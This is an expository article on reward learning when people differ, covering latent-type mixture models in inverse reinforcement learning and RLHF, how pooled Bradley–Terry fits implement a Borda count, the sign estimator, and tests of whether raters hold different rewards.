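# Learning rewards from people who want different things: latent types in inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

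## Reward learning when people differ

Reward learning uses what people do to estimate what they want. It produces a reward, a function that assigns a number to each situation, action or piece of text, with higher numbers for things someone wants more. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down directly, as with a robot that should clean a table or a chatbot that should give good answers. The evidence comes either from demonstrators (people, animals or other agents whose behaviour serves as data) or from raters, who compare or score outputs.

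Reward learning usually fits one reward to everyone's data, even though drivers clearly differ in what they want, as do patients and readers of chatbot answers. Economists faced this problem much earlier in data on workers and consumers. One of their solutions was to assign each person to an unobserved type whose members share one reward, and to estimate the types along with the rewards. Several lines of work in machine learning now do the same.

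### Rewards from behaviour

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes a sequence of decisions with partly random outcomes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

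A cyclist rides to work each morning. At one junction she can stay on the main road, which takes ten minutes among lorries, or turn onto a river path, which takes twenty. Her state is her position, her actions are the two turnings, and her reward falls with each minute and each lorry. Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from the log of her rides and searches for a reward that would explain them. If she takes the path nearly every day, the lorries must reduce her reward more than the ten extra minutes do.

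A model in which she always took the best action would give her one odd morning on the main road a probability of zero. Researchers therefore work with soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing sensibly afterwards, and $V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$ is a smoothed version of the value of the best available action. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise in the person's choices. She almost always takes the best action when $\sigma$ is near zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. Only the ratio of reward to $\sigma$ affects behaviour, so most work fixes $\sigma$ at one.

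Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount how economists and machine-learning researchers reached this formula separately. In the economists' version, the person always chooses the best action for her, but her reward includes a momentary shock that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, she earns a bonus for keeping her policy random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions imply the same policy when their scales match, so no log of states and actions could distinguish them.

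The economists' version shows where the trouble with differing people begins. Rawat and Rust introduce the shocks precisely because different individuals in the same observed state make different choices. But the standard model draws a fresh shock for every choice, independent of the last, and fresh shocks cannot represent a rider who prefers the river every single day while her neighbour prefers the road. Whatever persists from one choice to the next has to go into the reward, and in the standard likelihood (the probability of the data, which the analyst maximizes) there is one reward for everybody:

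$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\prod_{i}\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$

The index $i$ runs over people and $t$ over each person's choices. The reward parameters $\theta$ have no index $i$ because everyone shares them. The full likelihood also includes the state transition probabilities. A shared reward can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite work by Barnes and colleagues, who fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Routes could improve on average and still get worse for travellers with unusual tastes.

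### Rewards from comparisons

Raters' data are simpler in one respect, since nothing happens after the choice. A rater sees two responses, $a$ and $b$, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that she picks $a$ as

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

which is soft-optimal choice with two options, no future and $\sigma$ equal to one. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives $a$ a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Since only the difference enters, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

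To train a language model, developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model that makes the observed picks as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses receive high rewards, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. During the reinforcement learning stage, the raters influence the language model only through the reward model, so a mistake about whose preferences the reward represents passes directly into the language model's behaviour.

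The reward model also has no information about who the raters were, because developers pool their data anonymously, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model "hidden context", and they prove that ordinary preference learning averages over it using a particular voting rule, which can produce surprising results.

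### A sum over types

Suppose instead that there are $K$ types, that type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, and that its members have reward $r_k$. Nobody observes a person's type. The probability of everything person $i$ did is then

$$L_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}P(c_{it}\mid r_k),$$

where $c_{it}$ is her choice on occasion $t$ and $P$ is the soft-optimal or the Bradley–Terry formula. In words: for each type, multiply the share of the type by the probability of all her choices under its reward, then add up over the types. Multiplying $L_i$ over all people gives the likelihood of a mixture model.

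The sum over types is outside the product over choices because each person keeps the same type for all her choices. If the sum were inside, the model would draw a new type for each choice. With one choice per person, the two versions are the same, and the formula reduces to the discrete mixed logit in Tomlinson and Benson (2020), *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, which sums the populations' soft-optimal choice probabilities, weighted by each population's share.

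Suppose every cyclist in one town is indifferent between the road and the path, and takes the road with probability one half. In a second town, half the cyclists take the road nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. If each cyclist is observed once, half are on the road in both towns, so no amount of such data can distinguish the towns. A single reward fitted to the second town gives road and path equal value, which describes none of its cyclists. Observing each cyclist on two mornings reveals the difference. In the first town, half the cyclists take the same route twice. In the second, 82 per cent do, with 41 per cent taking the road both times and 41 per cent the path.

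Data like these, with several choices from each person linked by an identifier, are called panel data. Repeated choices also help an observer infer a person's type. In the divided town, a rider seen once on the road belongs to the road-loving type with probability 0.9. If she takes the road on all three mornings observed, that probability exceeds 0.998. The most common fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between computing these probabilities, called responsibilities, and refitting each type's reward.

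Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the panel. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study what an analyst can learn from overall choice shares alone when she knows which options some types never choose, as vegans never choose meat. They find that observing several occasions of choice strengthens the inference, and give conditions under which it yields both the shares of the types and how each type chooses. A soft-optimal choice model provides no such knowledge, because it gives every type some probability of choosing every option.

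### Workers and unemployment

The econometric work on types grew partly out of a puzzle about unemployment. Suppose half of the newly unemployed have a 50 per cent chance of finding a job in any month and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. In the first month, 30 per cent of the whole group find jobs. In the second month, only about 24 per cent of those remaining do, because more of the people with the higher chance have already left. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike would conclude that being out of work lowers a person's chances, even though each person's chances stayed the same.

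Analysts knew of the problem and corrected for it by assuming a convenient shape for the distribution of the unobserved differences. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, showed with theoretical and empirical examples that the estimates were very sensitive to the shape chosen. They proposed estimating the distribution from the data as well. On a sample of unemployed workers, their estimates agreed with the standard theory of job search, unlike the conventional ones. This agreement is weak evidence for their method, since the theory might be wrong, but their finding about sensitivity does not depend on the theory.

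Heckman and Singer's estimator in effect treats the unobserved differences as taking a limited number of distinct values, called mass points, without fixing the number in advance. A later simulation study, *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*, notes that many researchers nonetheless assume at most two, or stop looking for more when they run into computational problems. Reward learning researchers call mass points types, but Heckman and Singer used them to approximate a distribution of unknown form, which might well be smooth, so finding that three types fit best does not establish that people come in three kinds.

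Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, followed a sample of young American men for eleven years as they moved between school, work and different occupations. They estimated a dynamic model of these decisions, with forward-looking choice and a few unobserved types of worker. They judged that an extended version of the model fitted the data very well and gave reasonable forecasts of later work and wages. As in inverse reinforcement learning with types, the model has a decision process and a reward with unknown parameters, and each person's long record of choices provides a good deal of information about his type.

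### What changes for reward learning

The mixture likelihood applies unchanged. For example, Islam's 2026 dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, presents a method that groups demonstrations by their unobserved rewards while learning a policy for each group. On 53 demonstrations by students using a probability tutor, it predicted the students' study decisions better than methods that assume a common reward.

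Much of the economists' practice is harder to carry over to neural rewards. An economist's reward often has a handful of coefficients on named features such as wages or travel time, so two types can be compared by their coefficients. A neural reward has no such coefficients, so two types can be compared only by the scores their rewards assign to the same inputs. Each additional type also means estimating another flexible function from a smaller share of the data.

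The options differ too, because a worker chooses from a short list of occupations that thousands of others also face, while a rater compares two texts that perhaps no other rater will ever see. Disagreement between raters must then be inferred with a model that generalizes from one pair of texts to another, and some of the apparent disagreement may be that model's error. A rater may also contribute only a few comparisons, whereas Keane and Wolpin had eleven years of data on workers' choices. If a dataset lacks rater identifiers, it doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person.

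The two fields also estimate rewards for different purposes. Rawat and Rust observe that econometricians mostly want to predict the effects of policy changes, while machine-learning researchers want to train an agent. An economist who has estimated three types of people can predict how each would respond to a new tax and add up the responses, weighted by each type's share of the population. A developer who has found three types of rater usually releases only one language model, and must decide how to treat the raters whose reward it does not follow.

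### Why choices vary

Two raters who disagree need not be of different types. At least four things make choices vary, and they call for different treatment.

- **Stable differences between people.** One rater likes short answers and another likes thorough ones, this week and next. The mixture likelihood describes this case.
- **Change within a person.** Tastes drift, goals shift in the middle of a task, and circumstances the model never sees, such as rain on the river path, alter what someone wants. Kops and colleagues note that the algebra of types applies equally to one person in different states of mind at different times. The sum over types then no longer belongs outside the whole of her record. In a later chapter Islam accordingly divides each demonstration into stretches and allows the reward to differ between them.
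- **Random error.** People misread, tire and click the wrong button. Soft-optimal choice and Bradley–Terry allow for slips that are independent of one another. They do not allow for a habit, such as always favouring the first answer shown, which looks in the data exactly like a preference. Differences in care cause trouble too: a careless rater with the same reward as a careful one behaves like someone with a scaled-down reward, and a mixture model may give her a type of her own.
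- **Mixed labelling criteria.** A dataset may combine judgements that people made under different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons concern how helpful a response is and others how harmless. A model fitted to the combined data meets contradictory labels that come from the instructions and need not reflect any difference between the raters.

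Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all these sources of variation as hidden context, which is right for working out what a single fitted reward will do. But how a developer should respond depends on the source. If the criteria were mixed, the developer can record which instruction applied and need not model people. If the variation is random error, the developer needs more data or several judgements of the same pair. Stable differences between people are the reason to model types, and they raise the question of whose reward a shared system should serve, which the other sources need not raise.

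The questions, in the order in which they arise, are these:

- What does a single reward measure when the people behind the data disagree?
- Do a given set of raters in fact hold different rewards, and how much of the difference do their demographics explain?
- What could demonstrations by many people reveal about their rewards, even with unlimited data?
- How does one fit types to demonstrations when their number is known, when it is not, and when one person's reward changes over time?
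- What can comparisons, often only a few from each rater, reveal about types?
- Is it better to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, to fit several reward models, or to build each rater's reward from a few shared components?
- When the fitted rewards conflict, which single policy should a developer train?

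## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

A developer can fit one reward to everyone's comparisons even when the raters want opposite things. This pooled reward often isn't close to the population-average reward, which is the average of the raters' own rewards, and the two can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

### One pair of responses

Suppose that 70 per cent of raters value response A over response B by 1 point, while the other 30 per cent value B over A by 5 points. All of them choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Write $\Lambda(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function. A rater in the majority picks A with probability $\Lambda(1)=0.731$, and a rater in the minority with probability $\Lambda(-5)=0.007$. Over the whole population, A wins

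$$0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.007\approx 0.514$$

of the comparisons. The pooled reward must reproduce that 51.4 per cent with a single gap between A and B, and the gap that does so is $\log(0.5137/0.4863)\approx 0.055$. The average gap is $0.7\times 1-0.3\times 5=-0.8$. The pooled reward therefore puts A slightly ahead, while the average puts B well ahead. More data would not help, because 0.055 is the value on which the pooled fit converges.

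Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an example of this form to show that the error has no upper limit. As the minority's dislike of A grows, with the majority fixed at 70 per cent, A still wins at least $0.7\times 0.731$, or 51.2 per cent, of comparisons. The pooled reward therefore still favours A, while A's average reward falls without bound.

A gap of 0.055 is small, but training can magnify it. In standard RLHF, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(\lambda r)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number $\lambda$ is large when the penalty for moving away from the original model is small. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a large $\lambda$ can turn a small gap into a big shift in behaviour. With $\lambda=20$, the pooled gap triples the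 odds of A over B, whereas the average reward would have cut those odds by a factor of almost nine million.

### Ranking by win rate

With more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting produces exactly this ranking, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

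The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity back to the mathematician Zermelo. At the best fit, no small change to one response's score can improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to the score $\hat r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\Lambda\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The left-hand side adds up how often the fitted reward predicts that raters will prefer $a$ to each alternative, and the right-hand side adds up how often they do. The fit therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate, though not necessarily its win rate in any particular pair. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same alternatives, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their win rates.

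The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two responses, but with three it can rank a response above one that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with the following population, whose raters always pick the response they value more.

| Response | Reward, 60% of raters | Reward, 30% of raters | Reward, 10% of raters | Average reward | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
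| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

X has the highest average reward, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the pooled reward ranks Y first because Y beats Z in 90 per cent of comparisons and X beats Z in only 60 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, for raters like these, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. A reward of 10 for X therefore has the same effect as a reward of 4, since either puts X at the top of that rater's list.

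Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest ballots. In the table, the raters who favour X truly prefer Y to Z. If a fifth of them claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's win rate against Z would fall from 90 to 78 per cent and its overall win rate to 59 per cent, and X would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport to influence the learned model, but they do not test whether anyone does. An organized group of users might have reason to misreport, but a paid rater with no stake in the model has little.

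The ranking also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types and three responses. One type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the first two responses stay equally common in the data and the share of the third rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the pooled fit ranks the first response highest instead of the second. This switch happens even with unlimited data and no change in either type's rewards.

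Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer among groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer entered the comparisons could reorder the Borda ranking in 306 questions and change the top answer in 136. These rewards come from a choice model applied to group answers, so the figures indicate how fragile such rankings can be, not how often any deployed system makes errors. The problem may be worse for language models than for surveys. Halpern and colleagues note that a model asked the same question many times produces many paraphrases of a few answers, and that Borda-type rules are sensitive to near-duplicates. The number of paraphrases in the sample can then affect the scores.

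### What anonymous comparisons leave out

In general, no fitting method can recover the average from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values A at zero. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so the average for B is 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so the average is −1. Noise-free raters pick B half the time in both populations. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one.

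This result also holds for Bradley–Terry raters, even though the noise in their choices carries some information about how strongly they feel. The 51.4 per cent in the worked example would be the same if every rater valued A over B by 0.055. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous model of choice, provided that nothing in the data links choices to people or their types. Panel data contain such links, which is why a second morning's rides were enough to distinguish the two towns of cyclists.

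Numerical ratings would avoid the problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters could report their rewards as numbers, a least-squares fit would converge on their average. But the raters would all have to use the numbers in the same way, and two people with the same reward for a response may rate it differently.

The average of people's rewards, which the pooled reward fails to match, has a similar problem. A careful rater's choices look like those of someone with larger rewards, so averaging treats consistent choices as strong preferences, which is sometimes a poor assumption.

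Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order does match the average order if each rater's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Fresh errors of judgement may meet these conditions, but lasting tastes usually don't, since a rater who likes one short answer more than average will probably like the next one more than average too.

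### Undecided people count most

The Borda theorem describes which responses win. Aouad and colleagues ask instead which people the pooled reward reflects. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as its length or its politeness. Rater $i$ has a vector of weights $\theta_i$, and if $x$ is the difference in features between two responses, she picks the first with probability $p_i(x)=\Lambda(x\cdot\theta_i)$. If the differences $x$ in the dataset follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the pooled fit recovers

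$$\hat\theta\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[v_i\,\theta_i\big],\qquad v_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_i(x)\,(1-p_i(x))\big].$$

The pooled weights are thus an average of everyone's weights, where person $i$ counts in proportion to $v_i$. The product $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to choose either option and about 0.01 for someone who is 99 per cent sure, so the raters with the firmest views count least.

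The worked example carries over to this setting. Suppose there is one feature with a standard Gaussian distribution, and 70 per cent of raters give it a weight of +1 while 30 per cent give it a weight of −5. Then $v_i$ is about 0.207 for the majority and 0.075 for the minority. The pooled weight has the sign of $0.7\times0.207\times1-0.3\times0.075\times5\approx+0.03$, so it is positive, although the average weight is −0.8.

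Raters with very strong views keep a roughly fixed amount of influence on the pooled fit, so Aouad and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the fit ignores the most decided raters altogether in the limit. As a rater's weights grow, $v_i$ shrinks in inverse proportion, and the product $v_i\theta_i$ levels off instead of vanishing. In the one-feature case its size approaches 0.4, and the minority's weight of −5 already brings it to 0.38.

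### The sign estimator

In the worked example, no raters on the other side hold views as strong as the minority's. Aouad and colleagues show that the average can be recovered, at least as a ranking, if the population is symmetric. Symmetry means that for every rater whose gap between two responses exceeds the average gap by some amount, another rater's gap falls short of it by the same amount.

If raters' reward gaps between two responses, A and B, are spread symmetrically around their average, the response with the higher average reward wins the majority of comparisons. When the average gap is zero, each rater who leans towards A is balanced by one who leans equally towards B, so A wins exactly half the time. If the average gap then rises in A's favour, every rater becomes a little more likely to pick A, so A wins more than half. When this symmetry holds for every pair, the majority identifies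 the response with the higher average reward in each one. The ordinary pooled fit does not use this fact directly, because it tries to match the size of every win rate with a single reward and has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others.

The sign estimator asks only which response should win. It chooses the reward whose predicted winner agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the gap:

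$$\hat r\in\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is +1 if the rater picked $a$ and −1 if she picked $b$. Counting agreements gives a function with jumps, and finding its exact maximum is computationally hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training proceeds. They prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks at about the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The estimator recovers the order of the average rewards, or the direction of the average weights, but not their size.

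Symmetry is a weaker condition than the independence under which the pooled fit works, and it holds in the most common econometric model of varied tastes, where people's weights follow a normal distribution. Suppose that half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. With Gaussian features, the pooled fit tilts about 13 degrees towards brevity, because the raters who like brevity have weaker preferences and so count for more. The sign estimator corrects this tilt.

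Symmetry fails in the worked example, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the pooled fit. It ranks A first because A wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons. The estimator cannot help an intense minority whose views have no mirror image in the majority.

To test the method on more realistic opinions, Aouad and colleagues built 200 personas from survey respondents' answers to about 500 questions each. They prompted the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate how each persona would choose between the answers in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each persona and treated the mean of these vectors as the true average. The pooled reward's weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. The pooled reward disagreed with the true average on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign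 estimator on about 8 per cent. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' weights twelvefold, these shares rose to 18 and 11 per cent.

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the improvement suggests some robustness to violations of it. But the personas' preferences are a language model's estimates of what people would choose, and they may be more alike than real people's preferences, since two personas' probabilities of preferring a response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The angles also overstate the practical effect of the errors. A fit 63 degrees off still chose the same response as the true average in 88 per cent of pairs, presumably because many of the 2,880 features matter little to most choices.

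### How the minority's share matters

When groups disagree outright, their relative sizes in the data determine whose preferences the pooled reward predicts well. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using GPT-4 with different preference prompts to simulate two groups of raters. It trained one reward model on their combined comparisons and varied the ratio of the groups.

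| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's choices has already occurred when the majority is only twice the minority's size. At that point, the pooled reward predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. As the majority's share grows further, accuracy on the minority's choices falls another seven points, with no gain in accuracy on the majority's.

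A developer could easily overlook this if she tested the reward on raters in the same proportions as the training data. Overall accuracy at 10:1 would then be $(10\times0.716+0.420)/11 = 0.689$, almost the same as the 0.686 at 1:1. The paper's own total falls from 0.686 to 0.568 because it weights the two groups equally.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of a single group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. Their experiment has only ten test users in each group, and GPT-4 acting under a prompt may apply a preference more consistently than a person would. The fall at 2:1 may therefore be steeper than among human raters, who rarely disagree so completely. Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting several rewards and training a policy for the worst-off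 group.

### Pooling demonstrations

Demonstrations produce a related error. The usual maximum-entropy method assumes that people choose soft-optimally and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Maximizing the likelihood then makes the fitted model reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, the totals of each feature over a demonstration. This is similar to the comparison case, where the fit matched average win rates. Different groups of people can produce the same average feature counts.

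The cyclists at the junction now have a third option. The main road takes 10 minutes and has 10 lorries. The river path takes 20 minutes and has none. The back streets take 15 minutes and have 5 lorries. Half the riders lose 1 point per minute and 0.1 per lorry, and nearly always take the main road. The other half lose 0.1 per minute and 1 per lorry, and nearly always take the river path. About 1 ride in 100 uses the back streets.

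The average ride is 15 minutes long with 5 lorries, the same as the back-street ride, which hardly anyone takes. A pooled reward linear in minutes and lorries must score the back streets halfway between the other two routes. Since the main road and the river are equally popular, the fitted reward scores all three routes the same. It matches the average minutes and lorries exactly, but predicts that a third of riders will take the back streets.

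Now suppose that a new cut-through reduces the back streets to 14 minutes and 4 lorries. They still get only about 3 per cent of rides, because each group prefers another route. The pooled model can now reproduce the share of every route exactly, but only by making the back streets less attractive than the others. Since the back streets have fewer minutes and fewer lorries than the average of the other two routes, the fitted reward must rise by about 1.35 points for each extra minute and each extra lorry. It therefore implies that riders enjoy delay and lorries, though every rider in the data dislikes both. A planner who optimized this reward would build slow roads full of lorries. A reward can thus fit pooled behaviour closely without describing anyone, and such a reward is likely to fail as soon as the available choices change.

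### When pooling is acceptable

Pooling preserves the ranking of any two responses on which all raters agree. If everyone values A above B, each rater is also more likely to pick A than B against any third response, so A has both the higher Borda count and the higher average value. The ranking holds even if raters differ in how much they prefer A, as long as the reward model is flexible enough to reproduce the win rates.

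Mild disagreement is also fairly safe, and problems arise mainly when disagreement is both strong and lopsided. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so averaging choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging rewards. If we divide the rewards in the worked example by five, 70 per cent of raters favour A by 0.2 and 30 per cent favour B by 1. The pooled gap is then −0.14, close to the average gap of −0.16.

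One can still defend the pooled reward as a fair way to settle a disagreement because, like a vote, it limits how much any one person can affect the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. An average reward would let a small group with strong enough feelings decide what a chatbot says to everyone. Inferring rewards from comparisons also confuses how strongly people feel with how consistently they choose, so a developer has some reason to prefer a rule that mostly ignores strength.

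Aouad and colleagues defend the average by appealing to Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk. But Harsanyi's utilities describe preferences among gambles, while the rewards being averaged come from choices between fixed responses, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore does not show whether these are the right rewards to add up.

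Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable responses, so one that everyone tolerates can beat one that a narrow majority loves. Critics say it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types: one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. The pooled reward ranks the medium summary first, although the long and short ones have a higher average reward. The medium summary may be a sensible compromise or may suit hardly anyone, depending on what the system is for. Shirali and colleagues favour using the average, but call the choice a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

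The defence is weaker when developers get the rule by default from a standard fitting procedure, as they usually do. The rule's ranking can change with the sample of responses, even if nobody's preferences do. Small decisions in preparing the data can also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. That gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. In the table of X, Y and Z, it would put X first instead of Y. In the worked example, reducing the pair to the majority's choice would treat A's 51.4 per cent as unanimous.

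## How to test whether raters hold different rewards

Pooling does little harm when raters share a reward and disagree only by chance, so a developer should check whether her raters' rewards really differ before she fits several. The easiest evidence to get is data she probably already has, with one anonymous answer per rater on each pair. For better evidence, she must record who answered what or ask some raters the same question twice.

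### What anonymous labels can show

As the two towns of cyclists showed, raters can split evenly because they are all torn and pick at random, or because they form two opposed camps. They can also split evenly because nobody has a preference and they choose arbitrarily when the interface forces them to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels cannot distinguish these three cases.

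Their model gives each rater a lasting type $z$. On any occasion, a rater may prefer A (scored +1), prefer B (−1) or have no preference (0). Let $m(z)$ be the average score that a rater of type $z$ would give over many occasions, and let $a(z)$ be the probability that she has no preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\operatorname{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a(z)].$$

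Here $\mu$ is the overall lean towards A, $\tau$ is the persistent variance (how much the raters' own leanings differ from one another), and $\alpha$ is the share of occasions on which raters have no preference. If the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin. The coin favours neither side on average, so a random rater picks A with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. Anonymous labels therefore reveal $\mu$, but they leave the other two quantities anywhere in the range

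$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

For every combination in this range, there is a population that fits the data exactly. Even a clear majority narrows the range of $\tau$ only slightly. If 70 per cent of raters pick A, then $\mu=0.4$, and $\tau$ can still be anything from 0 to 0.84. Any test to distinguish two such populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many anonymous labels it uses. The developer therefore cannot tell whether to collect more labels, model the raters' types or, if raters have no view, offer a "no preference" button.

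The theorem treats each pair separately. Anonymous labels on many overlapping pairs can reveal a little more, because a single Bradley–Terry reward links the win rates. In the earlier population of raters choosing among X, Y and Z, X beats Y in 60 per cent of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1) and Y beats Z in 90 per cent (9 to 1). Under a single Bradley–Terry reward these odds multiply, so X would beat Z with odds of 13.5 to 1, or in 93 per cent of comparisons. X beats Z in only 60 per cent, so no single Bradley–Terry reward could produce all three win rates.

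Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, ran a check of this kind on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. No set of scores, one per model, could reproduce about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone produces some misfit, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best single-score model. The misfit averaged 2.5 per cent in these simulations and reached the observed level in only 0.8 per cent of them.

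The votes therefore reject a single score, but by only a small margin, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes also don't show why a single score fails. The voters may want different things, but they also asked different questions, and one model may be better than another at code but worse at poetry. Distributional preference learning estimates hidden context from anonymous labels too, but only by assuming a form for the distribution of rewards.

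### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated questions measure the persistent variance directly. If each forced choice is scored as $y=+1$ for A and $y=-1$ for B, two answers $y$ and $y'$ conflict when their product is −1, so the probability of a conflict is $(1-\mathbb{E}[yy'])/2$.

If the answers come from two different raters, they are independent, and the average product is $\mu^2$. If they come from one rater of type $z$, and her slips on the two occasions are independent, the average product is $m(z)^2$. Averaging over raters gives $\mathbb{E}[m(z)^2]=\mu^2+\tau$. Hence

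$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater disagrees with herself.

Suppose raters fall into two equal camps, like the cyclists in the divided town, and each camp picks its favourite 90 per cent of the time. Two random raters then disagree 50 per cent of the time, while a single rater contradicts herself 18 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.32, and the persistent variance is twice that, 0.64, which is the square of the camps' average scores of +0.8 and −0.8. If every rater instead picked each option half the time, both rates would be 50 per cent and the persistent variance would be zero.

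Repeating a question does not reveal $\alpha$, because a rater who answers at random for lack of a preference produces the same pattern of answers as one who is torn between the options. A "no preference" option measures $\alpha$ directly, and Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both repeated questions and this option to recover all three quantities.

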